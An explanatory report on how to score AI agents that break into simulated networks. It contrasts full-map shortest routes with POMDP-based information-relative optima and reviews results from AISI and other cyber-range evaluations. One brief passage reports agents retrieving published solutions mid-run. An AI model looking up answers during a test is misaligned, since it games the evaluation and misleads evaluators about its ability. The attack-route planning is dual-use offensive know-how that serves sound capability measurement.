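# Scoring AI Intrusion Routes: Hindsight-Optimal and Information-Relative Standards

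## Attack graphs, test networks and what an AI agent knows at the start

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for testing attackers or defenders. Armed forces and companies use ranges to train people. AI developers, security firms and government institutes now also use them to test how well an AI agent can break into a network on its own. The agent is a language model that runs commands, reads the output and decides what to do next. The evaluator puts it at a starting point, sets a goal such as administrator control of a certain machine, and records what happens.

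The record shows whether the agent got in, but judging how well it chose its route requires a standard of comparison. The obvious standard is the effort the best attacker would have needed, which depends on what that attacker knows at the start. An attacker with a complete map of the network, including its weaknesses, can simply take the route that requires the least effort. One who starts out knowing as little as the agent must also spend effort on discovering the network, so the two can need very different amounts of effort to get in.

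### Footholds, exploits and routes

Each machine on a network is a host. A foothold is the control an attacker already has, such as the ability to run commands as an ordinary user on one host. A scan gathers information without changing the attacker's control. An exploit uses a weakness to gain more control. The distinction between scans and exploits is less clear in practice, because a failed exploit also gives the attacker information.

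*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of an attack. Attackers look over what the network exposes to the outside, break into one exposed service to get a foothold, and then extend their access from host to host inside.

An attack graph is a diagram of all this. Its nodes are footholds or privileges, and its edges are the actions that lead from one to another. In a small example, the attacker begins at "user on host 1". One edge leads to "administrator on host 1" and another to "user on host 2", and the attacker can reach the target only from host 2. A route is a path through the graph from the start to the goal. Edges often have preconditions, such as a password that the attacker must first find elsewhere.

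Each action has a cost, and a route's cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. The evaluator chooses what to count, such as steps, hours, money, or a penalty for each action likely to raise an alarm. This choice can change which route is best. In the tests described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents received no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts. Under that rule, a route that triggers alerts ties with a route of the same length that doesn't.

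In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) placed AI defenders in the test network to harden hosts and respond to intrusions during the attack. In a military-style scenario, adding the defenders reduced the attacker's total from all 16 hosts to none. Edges of the attack graph can disappear during such a run, so a route that was open at the first move may be closed by the fifth.

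A fixed route is a list of actions written in advance, such as exploiting host 2 and then host 5. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from everything done and observed so far. For example, a policy might scan host 2, exploit it if the scan finds the weakness, and otherwise go to host 3. The same policy can produce different routes on different networks. If an attacker has a complete map and faces no defender and no chance events, a policy has no advantage over a fixed route, because the attacker would learn nothing new from its observations. An agent without the map does need a policy, but the log of a run contains only the single route that the policy produced that time.

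### How evaluators score a run

AISI describes its ranges as networks that experts build into sequential attack chains, starting when the attacker already has access. The best known is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network with four subnets (separate sections) and about 20 hosts. The planned attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. A second range, Cooling Tower, centres on operational technology, the computers that run industrial machinery.

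AISI scores these ranges by how many attempts reached the end and how many steps of the planned sequence the agent completed on average. It published the first full solve in April 2026 and stronger results that May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reports the average step count for that model, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports the number of full solves.

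| Model | The Last Ones: attempts solved | The Last Ones: average steps, of 32 | Cooling Tower: attempts solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (April) | 0 of 10 | 16 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | 22 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | 6 of 10 | – | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (May) | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Kimi K3 (July) | 1 of 10 | 17 | – |

The number of complete runs and the average step count give different information. In April, Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, three of which completed all 32 steps. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps, which is more than halfway. The step count can also help locate a failure. On Cooling Tower, the April version got stuck in the ordinary office-IT part of the network, so AISI warned against reading the result as weakness at attacking industrial systems.

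If the true success rate is the same in every run, three solves in ten attempts are consistent, at the usual 95% level, with any rate between about 7% and 65%. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Controlled to the Wild* why a single run is even less informative. An agent makes a long series of model calls, each of which can come out differently, and small early differences grow into different attacks. They recommend repeating runs and reporting the spread alongside the average.

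More attempts would make both scores more precise, but neither would measure how well the agent chose. An agent that went straight to the goal and one that wandered for days before reaching it get the same mark for solving the range. For example, Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reported that two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, a newer AISI range with no planted attack path, in every completed run. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. For The Last Ones, AISI plots the average number of steps against the tokens used (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes), up to 100 million per attempt. This plot allows models to be compared with each other, but it doesn't show the minimum resources anyone would have needed to get through.

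Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues instead count captured flags, which are strings of text hidden on target machines, or hosts the agent gained full control of. Conde and colleagues also list evaluations that compare an agent's actions with a reference workflow written by experts. These evaluations come closer to scoring the route itself, but an agent can lose marks for finding a good route that the experts did not write down.

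The security company Irregular comes closest to addressing the question of a best route. Its undated working draft, *CyScenarioBench*, describes a benchmark of multi-stage attack scenarios. The designers study real incidents and turn them into attack trees, branching diagrams that record what each step requires and what depends on it. One of the metrics is "divergence from optimal decision policies", which is the kind of score this report examines.

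Irregular does not define the optimal policy, however, or state what information it is assumed to have. In one reading of the draft, the policy has the full attack tree, which the designers write before any agent sees the scenario. But the designers also want to test choices "under uncertainty", which would fit a policy limited to the information the agent has. The difference affects how to score "incorrect branching choices", another item on the list. Every branch that leads nowhere is an error if the policy has the full tree, but otherwise the verdict depends on whether the agent could have known. Irregular keeps its scenarios private, so outside readers cannot settle the question by looking at the tasks.

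### What the evaluator tells the agent

An information-relative standard must specify what the agent knew at the start, and tests differ widely on this. *Shell or Nothing* (Mai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares nine AI hacking agents by the information each one receives about its target. Four of them (PentestGPT, PentestAgent, AutoPentest and CIPHER) get an IP address, the numerical address of a machine. The paper's own agent gets only a subnet, here meaning a range of addresses that includes the target's. VulnBot and HackSynth are listed as also receiving an entry point and an exploit path, and AutoAttacker and BreachSeek as receiving only the exploit path. An agent that has the exploit path has very little left to discover, so its score mostly reflects whether it can carry out a plan that someone else made.

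Mai and colleagues also compared four benchmarks. Their own, TermiBench, gives the agent only the subnet. Auto-Pen-Bench adds hints, which may include the names and versions of services or even a predefined way in. The comparison lists initial knowledge for the other two as "not specified", so anyone computing the best achievable result for them would have to guess the most important input.

TermiBench also varies the number of harmless services on its target hosts, which affects the two kinds of best attacker differently. Each host runs one vulnerable service alongside zero, one, three, five or seven harmless ones. An attacker with the map uses the same exploit on the same service however many there are, so the shortest route stays the same length. An agent that has only the subnet takes longer, because it must work out which of up to eight services is worth attacking.

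The agent in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* starts with partial information. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give it an entry point and a set of objectives, but no attack script. An agent may also have information beyond its starting instructions. They observed agents retrieving write-ups, meaning published solutions, and an agent that reads a solution halfway through a run has in effect obtained the map. Irregular builds fresh, private scenarios for a similar reason, since a model may otherwise recall the answer from its training.

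An evaluator can measure how much the starting information matters by running the same tasks with more or less of it. Liu and colleagues did this on eight company-like ranges with 156 internal hosts, using three information levels. At the lowest level, the agent gets the IP address of the entry point. The middle level adds the network layout, and the highest adds the specific known weaknesses and further hints. The best system they tested, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, solved 31.7% of the tasks that involve spreading through an internal network, and 46.3% with more concrete hints. On a separate set of tasks that involve breaking into web applications, hints raised its score from 16.1% to 33.0%.

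The model was the same in both conditions, so the gain is due to information and not to skill. The gain is large, with the score doubling on the web tasks. But more than half of the tasks remained unsolved even with the hints, so missing information explains only part of the failures. The rest must have other causes, such as poor execution, poor choices or running out of budget, but the success rates alone don't show how much each contributed.

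Irregular has also tried to measure how much information a scenario withholds. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a system for grading the difficulty of scenarios, including a scale for reconnaissance. The scale runs from 0, where the challenge supplies the exact address and service to attack, to 10, where almost nothing about a hardened target is apparent at first. The scenario's writers assign these grades before any AI system attempts it. The grades describe how hard the search is for a person, but not what a good searcher would have done at each point.

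### Two routes to one target

A small example can show where information enters, which is hard to see at a glance in a real range with many hosts and actions. In this example, an agent already has a foothold and must reach one target, which it can do by either of two routes.

- Route A costs 1 and works with probability 0.3. The agent can try it only once, and pays the 1 whether or not it works.
- Route B costs 4 and always works. It stays open after A has failed, so an agent that tries A without success can still take B, and then pays for both.

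The costs may stand for hours, hundreds of dollars or any other quantity that can be added up. The 0.3 can arise in two ways.

In the hidden-setting version, the network has a setting that is fixed before the run begins and that the agent cannot see. A is certain to work if the setting is favourable and certain to fail otherwise. The agent knows that the setting is favourable in 30% of the networks it might face. Before choosing, it can run a scan that reveals the setting, at a cost of 0.5.

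The pure-chance version has no such setting. Every network is alike, and whether A works on its one try depends on something nobody controls or can foresee, such as an accident of timing. A scan before the attempt would find nothing useful, because there is not yet any fact about whether A will work.

An agent about to try A faces the same odds in both versions. With a hidden setting, the person who built the network knows before the first move whether A will work, but with pure chance, the builder can't predict the result any better than the agent can.

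Suppose the hidden setting favours A, but the agent took B straight away and used 4 units. An evaluator with the log and the configuration file can see that A would have needed only 1. The agent had only a probability of 0.3 for the setting and the option of a scan. Before marking its choice against the best route, the evaluator has to specify whether "best" means best given the full configuration or best given what the agent knew.

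## The shortest route for someone who already has the map

The hindsight optimum is the length of the shortest route to the goal for someone who knows the whole network and how every chance event will turn out. In the two-route example, the hindsight optimum is 1 when the hidden setting favours A.

The hindsight optimum assumes an attacker who has the map and also knows how chance events will turn out. An attacker with only the map can aim only for the full-map optimum, which is the lowest expected cost when chance events remain unknown. If every exploit either always works or always fails on a given host, foresight adds nothing and the two optima are equal. Commercial attack-planning software has treated exploits this way since 2010, which makes the hindsight optimum easy to compute.

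### Why a single target makes it a shortest-path problem

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a network to find its weaknesses. Core Security sells a tool, Core IMPACT, that plans such attacks automatically. *Simulated Penetration Testing* (Hoffmann, 2015) describes the planning model behind it.

Each action in the model is an exploit of a known weakness. It requires that the attacker controls a source host, that the source has a connection to the target host, and that the target runs particular software in a particular version. The exploit gives the attacker control of the target as well and raises a counter called "time" by a fixed amount. Core Security calculates this amount by combining the exploit's running time with a statistic on how often it works. The planner looks for the sequence of actions that reaches the goal with the lowest total. An unreliable exploit therefore adds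 more to the total than a reliable one with the same running time, but the planner does not account for the possibility that it fails.

Hoffmann identifies five simplifying assumptions:

- The attacker knows the network graph, meaning which hosts exist and which of them connect.
- The attacker knows how each host is configured, and therefore which exploits work on it.
- The network is static, so no action changes a connection or a configuration.
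- The attacker never loses anything already gained.
- Each action is one hop, from a host the attacker controls to a new one.

The first two assumptions supply the map. Hoffmann considers both unrealistic for an outside attacker. The second is, in his view, unrealistic even for Core Security's own tool, because users maintain their own machines and nobody can track every configuration. Core IMPACT therefore scans the network before planning and gives the planner the most plausible configuration.

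Hoffmann considers it mostly harmless to assume a static network. Attackers sometimes change a setting to make another exploit possible, but a modeller can represent this by listing the machine once for each level of access. The assumption would fail on a range with active defenders, such as the one where AI defenders hardened hosts during the attack. The fourth assumption is common in attack-graph research because access rights and passwords usually stay useful unless someone detects the intrusion.

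The hop assumption turns planning into route-finding. Connections and configurations never change, so the planner can check them once at the start and discard every exploit that would fail. Each remaining exploit needs only control of its source host and yields only control of its target host, so the planner can draw it as an arrow from source to target, labelled with its cost.

In any plan that reaches the target, one action gives the attacker control of the target from a host the attacker already controls. An earlier action gives control of that host, and so on back to the start. Together these actions form a path, which costs no more than the plan that contains it. An attacker can also carry out any path from start to target as a plan. The minimum cost is therefore the same for plans and paths.

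The argument assumes a single target. With several, the paths to different targets may share their first hops, which the attacker needs to make only once. Finding the shortest combination of paths is then a Steiner tree problem, which is manageable for a small, fixed number of targets but becomes hard as the number grows. The argument also fails when an exploit needs both a foothold on one host and a password from another, because the attacker must complete two paths before using it. The hindsight optimum still exists in these cases, but finding it takes a more general planning program.

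### Dijkstra's algorithm on six hosts

The standard method for finding a cheapest path is the algorithm that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959. Suppose an attacker starts on host S and wants to control host T, with four other hosts, C, D, E and F, in between. The map shows nine exploits that work:

| From | To (cost) |
|---|---|
| S | C (2), D (5) |
| C | D (2), E (6) |
| D | E (1), F (4) |
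| E | F (4), T (5) |
| F | T (1) |

The algorithm keeps a list of the shortest distance found so far to each host. At every step it picks the host with the shortest distance that isn't yet final, marks that distance as final, and checks whether going through this host gives a shorter route to any other host.

| Step | Host settled | C | D | E | F | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S, at 0 | 2 | 5 | – | – | – |
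| 2 | C, at 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | – | – |
| 3 | D, at 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | – |
| 4 | E, at 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 5 | F, at 8 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 | T, at 9 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

In step 2, the algorithm finds that the route to D through C has a total of 2 + 2 = 4, less than the direct exploit's 5. It first reaches T in step 4, with a total of 10, and in step 5 it replaces that route with one through F that has a lower total. Tracing the entries backwards gives the route S, C, D, F, T, and the hindsight optimum is 9.

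Each settled cost is final because no exploit has a negative cost. Any other route to the cheapest unsettled host would have to pass through another unsettled host that already costs at least as much to reach.

The fastest route here has four hops. The route with the fewest hops, S, D, F, T, has three and takes 10 hours. An evaluator who counts actions could therefore hold an agent to a different route than one who counts hours on the same network.

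### How close trained agents came

Researchers have applied this kind of standard to reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Schwartz (2018), in *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning*, built a simulator for such agents and examined how optimal their attack paths were. Each of three simulated networks had 16 machines, two of which held sensitive documents and were worth 10 points each. Every scan or exploit subtracted 1 point, and an attacker had to take over at least three machines to reach both sensitive ones.

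Schwartz compared the agents' scores with a "theoretical max" of 20 − 3 = 17 points. To reach it, an attacker would need to go straight to the right three machines, scan nothing and have every exploit work the first time, although exploits in the simulator could fail. Schwartz tested three learning algorithms on each network, running every trained agent 30 times. The best runs scored between 15 and 17.

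These scores are less impressive than they look. The best of 30 runs is probably a lucky one, and one agent with a best score of 16 failed to complete the attack in a tenth of its runs. The agents had also practised on the same network they were tested on. Officially they knew only its layout, but the fastest algorithm made more than 265,000 practice attempts in two minutes of training. After that many attempts an agent has little left to discover, so a score near 17 mainly shows that it has learned the network.

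Becker, Reti and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing*, extended Schwartz's simulator and ran into this problem. In early tests, agents trained on a single network memorized it and skipped scanning. The team then shuffled the positions of the four target hosts, which gives 24 orderings for each of three scenarios, or 72 in total. Two of the scenarios contain two identical empty hosts, so they have only 12 different networks each. The team also made each exploit either always work or never work on a given host.

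Becker and colleagues knew a perfect attack path for each scenario and compared three learning algorithms with it. DQN, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, failed as soon as it had to learn two orderings at once. The simpler Q-learning, which stores those values in a lookup table, solved every ordering of one scenario and some orderings of the other two. A3C, which trains several copies of an agent in parallel, solved every ordering of all three. The table gives the average number of actions for A3C and for Penbox, an existing automated tool that follows a fixed decision tree.

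| Scenario | Minimum | Penbox | A3C trained on this scenario | A3C trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 9 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 22.3 |
| Wiretapping | 6 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 11.6 |
| Post-exploitation | 6 | 23.5 | 13.5 | 21.5 |

The paper's description of A3C's actions as "very close, if not perfect", compared with the optimal path, holds in the wiretapping scenario for the agent trained on it alone. In the other two scenarios, even the specialised agents took about twice the minimum number of actions. All three specialised agents still earned at least 90% of the maximum reward, because capturing a host added 100 points and each action subtracted at most 3, so an agent could waste eight actions and hardly lower its total.

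Some of the extra actions may have been necessary, since the agents had to find out which host was where, and the comparison with the perfect path can't show how many were avoidable. In the exploits scenario, though, Q-learning had the same information as A3C and solved all 24 orderings with an average of 12.4 actions, so about five of A3C's eight extra actions were avoidable.

### Success weighted by path length

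Researchers in robot navigation use the same comparison as a standard score. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, from 2018, recommended it as the main measure for robots that have to find their way to a goal in a building. It is called success weighted by path length, or SPL. For each attempt, the score is

S × ℓ / max(p, ℓ)

where S is 1 if the robot succeeded and 0 if it failed, ℓ is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and p is the length of the path the robot took. SPL is the average over all attempts. *SmallPlan* (2025), a paper on robot path planning, repeats some worked values. A robot that succeeds half the time, always by the shortest path, scores 0.5, and so does one that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary. A robot that succeeds half the time and travels twice as far scores 0.25.

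The evaluator measures ℓ on a complete map, which a robot entering the building for the first time doesn't have. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) made some allowance for this, suggesting that an SPL of 0.5 would be a good level of performance in reasonably complex places the robot had never seen. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still treats SPL as a key metric.

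It has also drawn criticism. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) points out that a robot that stops just outside the goal area gets zero, which makes average scores noisy, and that turning on the spot doesn't lower the score. The paper also warns against comparing scores between sets of tasks whose shortest paths differ greatly in length. The same problem would arise on cyber ranges. One wasted action lowers the score to 0.67 if the shortest route has two actions, but only to 0.95 if it has 20.

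*Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) objects that the shortest path is often not the fastest. Hugging every corner shortens a path but may force a robot to slow down, so SPL can favour a robot that moves in a simple but inefficient way. An evaluator of hacking agents makes a similar mistake by counting hops when the time an intrusion takes is what matters.

These criticisms are about how to measure the path and average the results. A better way to measure the path would address several of them, but it would still compare the robot with someone who knew the way.

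### Ten servers that look alike

The full-map shortest route is still worth using because the evaluator doesn't have to assume anything about what the agent believed, so two evaluators with the same map and edge weights get the same number. It is also quick to calculate. An ordinary computer can run Dijkstra's algorithm on a network of thousands of hosts in well under a second.

The result is also a lower bound on the length of any successful attack. Every such attack contains a path from the start to the target, so it can't be shorter than the shortest path, however lucky or well informed the attacker is. An agent that succeeds with a length close to that bound had little room to improve. If the map is complete, a defender can also conclude that an attacker whose budget is below the bound cannot succeed.

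An agent whose route is far longer than the bound is harder to judge. Suppose a network has ten servers that look the same from outside, and one of them holds a credential, such as a password, that opens the target. Inspecting a server adds 1 to the route's length, and so does using the credential. Someone with the map inspects the right server and uses the credential, for a total of 2.

An agent without the map has to search. The servers look alike, so the order of inspection doesn't matter, and the agent's best strategy is never to inspect the same server twice. The credential is equally likely to turn up at any inspection from the first to the tenth, so finding it takes 5.5 inspections on average. Using it takes one more action, so the best possible searcher needs an average of 6.5 actions.

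This searcher's SPL score is the hindsight cost divided by the actual cost. If the credential is in the first server, the score is 2/2 = 1. If it is in the tenth, the score is 2/11, or 0.18. The average over all ten positions is about 0.40. An agent that searches perfectly therefore averages less than the 0.5 that the 2018 navigation paper called a good level, and its individual scores vary more than fivefold although it follows the same policy every time.

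The score is also poor at identifying bad searchers. An agent that forgets which servers it has inspected and picks one of the ten at random each time needs ten inspections on average. Its expected route length is therefore 11, which is 69% longer than the best searcher's, yet its average score is about 0.35, only slightly below the best searcher's 0.40. An average of ratios gives quick finds so much weight that it hides most of the extra inspections, and in some cases it can even rank the agent with the longer expected route first.

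The number of look-alikes matters far more. With 100 servers, the shortest route in hindsight is still 2 steps, but the best searcher needs 51.5 steps on average, and its average score falls to about 0.08. An evaluator who ran the same agent on both networks might conclude that it had become much worse at choosing, when only the amount of searching required had changed. The harmless services that Mai and colleagues add to their test hosts could have the same effect.

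The gap also appears in the two-route example. In the 30% of networks where the hidden setting favours A, someone who knows the setting takes A and pays 1. In the other 70%, that person goes straight to B and pays 4. The average hindsight optimum is therefore

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1

An agent that can't see the setting can't average 3.1. If it tries A first, its total is 5 whenever A fails. If it goes straight to B, its total is 4, even in the networks where A would have made it 1. A scan would reveal the setting but add 0.5, which the person with the map avoids. The average is also 3.1 in the pure-chance version, but matching it there would require foresight that even the map's owner lacks.

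### When the map is missing a route

So far we have assumed that the map is complete. On a real range, the evaluator has only the designers' account of the network, and the agents may find something that isn't in it.

This happened on Zero Energy, the range with no planted route that both Astra models solved in every completed run. It is AISI's hardest range to date and simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger security than The Last Ones. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded (AISI, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*). AISI had switched off the models' misuse safeguards, and the range had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion.

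The agents also had a better starting position than AISI intended. Zorz reports that a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services without first taking over the outward-facing hosts. A graph of the intended design would have no edge for this shortcut, so every route computed from it would begin with a step the agents could skip.

The agents could also go beyond the graph by inventing actions. Zorz describes them forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. A search through an attack graph can find combinations of exploits that nobody had thought of, which Hoffmann notes is an advantage over handwritten attack trees. But the search can only combine exploits already on its list, which won't include a technique that an agent has just invented.

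A missing edge can make the computed optimum too high. Suppose the six-host network also has a direct edge from S to F with weight 3, which the designers overlooked. The true optimum is then 3 + 1 = 4, but the designers' graph still gives 9. An agent that finds the shortcut but adds 4 in unnecessary steps has a total of 8, which is still less than the computed optimum.

SPL would hide the mistake because its denominator is the larger of the agent's cost and the reference cost. The score can therefore never exceed 1, and both agents would get exactly 1.

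A map can also be wrong in the other direction, by listing an exploit that doesn't work on the actual host. The computed route may then be shorter than any route an attacker could take. Both errors can affect Core Security's planner because it uses the most plausible configuration, not a confirmed one. Hoffmann therefore describes optimality in such a crude model as "relevant, but not reliable, in practice".

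Evaluators can correct some of these errors by checking the logs after each set of runs, adding any new edges to the graph and recomputing the optimum. In the six-host example, the new reference length would be 4. The agent whose route has length 4 would keep its score of 1, and the agent with the length-8 route would drop to 0.5. If a later agent finds a shorter route, evaluators will have to lower both scores.

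## The best policy for an agent that must discover the network

An evaluator with a correct map can compute the shortest route, but an agent that starts without the map can follow that route only by luck. The information-relative optimum is the lowest expected route length for an agent that starts with a given belief about the network and must discover the rest. This expectation averages over all the networks the agent might be facing, weighted by their probability under that belief. Two agents on the same network can therefore have different optima if one starts with better information.

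The information-relative optimum for the search through ten look-alike servers, 6.5 actions, was easy to find because the servers were interchangeable. In most networks the agent also has to choose between scans and exploits that differ in effort and chance of success. Such choices are usually modeled as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Partially observable" means that the agent can't see everything about its situation. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action.

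*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces the model with a robot in an office building. The robot has a map of the corridors but isn't sure where it is, because some places look alike and it sometimes rolls too far. It can drive towards where the goal probably is, or first spend time looking for a landmark or reading a sign. An attacker has a similar choice between trying an exploit now and scanning first.

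### The parts of the model

The hidden-setting version of the two-route example is a very small POMDP, and it has all the parts:

- A state, s, describes the whole situation, including what the agent can't see. At the start there are two possible states, one with a favourable setting and one with an unfavourable setting.
- An action, a, is anything the agent can do, which here means the scan, route A or route B. Its cost in state s is c(s, a).
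- The transition probability Pr(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a turns state s into state s′. Route A leads to the goal with probability 1 if the setting is favourable and 0 if it isn't. The scan changes nothing.
- An observation, o, is what the agent sees after an action. Pr(o | s′, a) is the chance of seeing o when action a has led to state s′. The scan in this example is always right, so these chances are all 0 or 1.
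- The starting belief, b₀, gives the probability of each state before the first action. Here it is 0.3 for favourable and 0.7 for unfavourable.

Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2013), in *POMDPs Make Better Hackers*, built a model of this kind for penetration tests. Each state records the software on each machine and whether the attacker controls the machine, can reach it, or neither. Their smallest example has one machine with two programs, each of which may be absent, present but safe, or vulnerable, and a protection that is on or off. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 configurations. Two more states, for an attacker who has taken the machine and one who has given up, bring the total to 20. Every extra machine multiplies the number of configurations, so exact solutions soon become too slow to compute.

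The attacker in this model can scan, try an exploit or give up. Scans and exploits take time and may also carry a penalty for the risk of detection. This penalty is separate from time because a quick exploit may still be easy to detect.

A POMDP does not treat actions that gather information as a separate category. Kaelbling and colleagues consider this important because, in general, every action both changes the situation and provides information. A robot that stops to read a sign is delayed, and one that drives into a wall learns that the corridor is a dead end. Scans and failed exploits also have both effects.

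In the penetration-testing model, all the uncertainty is in the attacker's starting belief, because a machine's configuration determines which exploits will work on it and what each scan will show. Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann chose this design in *Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?* (2013) because running the same exploit again on the same machine gives the same result, so the attacker gains nothing by repeating a failed exploit.

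### How the belief changes

After taking action a and seeing observation o, the agent replaces its belief b with a new belief b′. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each state s′:

b′(s′) = Pr(o | s′, a) × [Σₛ Pr(s′ | s, a) b(s)] / Pr(o | b, a)

The sum in square brackets is the probability that the action has led to s′, before the agent takes the observation into account. The factor in front of it is higher the more likely the observation would be in s′. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

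If each configuration fully determines the result of every action, the agent updates its beliefs by ruling out the configurations that its observation contradicts. The workshop paper *Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?* gives an example with eight possible configurations of one machine, each with probability 1/8. A scan checks whether a certain port, a numbered channel for network traffic, is open. If it is open, six configurations remain, each with probability 1/6, and if it is closed, two remain, each with probability 1/2. A closed port would narrow the possibilities more, but the agent has only a 1/4 chance of finding one.

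The update is more complicated when actions are unreliable. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in a row of four squares, the third of which is the goal. The robot recognises the goal on reaching it, but the other three squares look the same, and it is equally likely to start on any of those three. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot west. The robot stays put if a move would take it past either end of the row.

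Suppose the robot moves east and doesn't see the goal. Before the observation, the probabilities of squares 1 to 4 are about 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30. The observation rules out square 3, the goal, and rescaling the other three gives 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east that also misses the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Although the three squares look the same, the robot can conclude that it probably started on square 4 and stayed there because the row ends, so it should now move west.

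This calculation used only the previous belief, the last action and the last observation. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that these are enough, because a correctly computed belief contains everything in the agent's history that bears on the present state. A policy can therefore be a rule that picks an action for each belief, and the agent doesn't need its full log.

However, the agent needs the whole belief. If it acts as if the most probable state were the true one, it can perform poorly, because it ignores its uncertainty and so has no reason to scan.

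### The equation for the best expected cost

Let V*(b) be the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal from belief b. It satisfies

V*(b) = minₐ { Σₛ b(s) c(s, a) + Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) V*(b′) }

where b′ is the belief that follows from action a and observation o, and V* is 0 once the agent has reached the goal. The first sum is the expected cost of the action itself. The second goes through everything the agent might observe and weights the best remaining cost after each observation by that observation's probability. The agent then takes the action with the smallest total. The information-relative optimum is V*(b₀), the value at the starting belief.

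*Goal-HSVI* (Horák, Bošanský and Chatterjee) uses this form for problems in which every action has a positive cost and the agent must reach a target. Other papers maximise a reward instead. Multiplying every reward by −1 turns it into a cost and leaves the best policy unchanged (Bonet and Geffner, 2009, *Solving POMDPs*).

The ten servers show the equation at work. Let V(n) be the best expected cost when n servers are left to inspect. The next inspection costs 1. With probability 1/n it turns up the credential, and using that costs one more. Otherwise the agent continues with n − 1 servers:

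V(n) = 1 + (1/n) × 1 + ((n − 1)/n) × V(n − 1)

With one server left, the cost is 2. With two, it is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5. Each further server adds 0.5, so the cost with ten is 6.5.

If the agent could see the true state, the equation would average only over chance events. If there were no chance events either, the lowest cost from a host would be the cost of the best next hop plus the lowest cost from there. Dijkstra's algorithm uses this relation, so the shortest-path calculation is the special case of a POMDP with no hidden information or randomness.

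The equation also shows that the full-map standard is, on average, at least as strict as the information-relative one. Horák and colleagues note that V* is a concave function of the belief. The information-relative optimum, which is the best cost when the agent is unsure which network it faces, is therefore never lower than the full-map optimum averaged over the same networks. The two are equal only if the missing information would not have lowered the agent's cost.

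Kaelbling and colleagues assume the agent has a complete and correct model of how the world behaves. For an intrusion, this means it knows every available action, the penalty for each one and how likely each kind of network is. It may not know which program a server is running, but it knows all the possible ones. An agent that invents a technique during the run could therefore beat the computed optimum, just as one with an unlisted shortcut could beat the computed shortest route.

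### When giving up is the best action

Route B always works, but many real targets have no such route. Without one, an attacker has to decide how long to keep trying. In the single-machine example of Sarraute and colleagues, the attacker controls one machine, wants to control another, and knows two exploits. The exploits target different programs, but both fail if a certain protection is on. Success earns a reward of 100 and each action subtracts 10, so an exploit is worth trying if its chance of working is above 10%.

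The starting belief gives the protection a probability of more than 70% of being on. At this point the second exploit has a chance of about 20%, so trying it has an expected value of

100 × 0.20 − 10 = +10

If the attacker tries the first exploit and it fails, the second has only about a 5% chance. Its expected value is now

100 × 0.05 − 10 = −5

The attacker should give up, although nothing about the machine has changed.

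An example with round numbers that fit these results shows where the drop comes from. Suppose 100 machines look the same to the attacker. On 75 of them, the protection is on and both exploits fail. On the other 25, each exploit works 80% of the time, independently of the other, so both work on 16 machines, only the first on 4, only the second on 4, and neither on 1. The second exploit therefore works on 20 of the 100 machines. But it works on only 4 (5%) of the 80 machines where the first fails, because 75 of those 80 have the protection on.

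An attacker who always stops after the first exploit averages +10 per machine, while one who always tries the second when the first fails averages only +6. Over 100 machines, the second exploit succeeds on four, for a net gain of 90 each, but wastes 10 on each of the other 76 where the first failed, so trying it gains 360 and loses 760.

The policy that stops will sometimes stop on one of those four machines. An evaluator who knows the configuration can see that the attacker quit one action before success. The attacker could not tell this machine from the other 79 on which the first exploit fails, and giving up was right on all of them.

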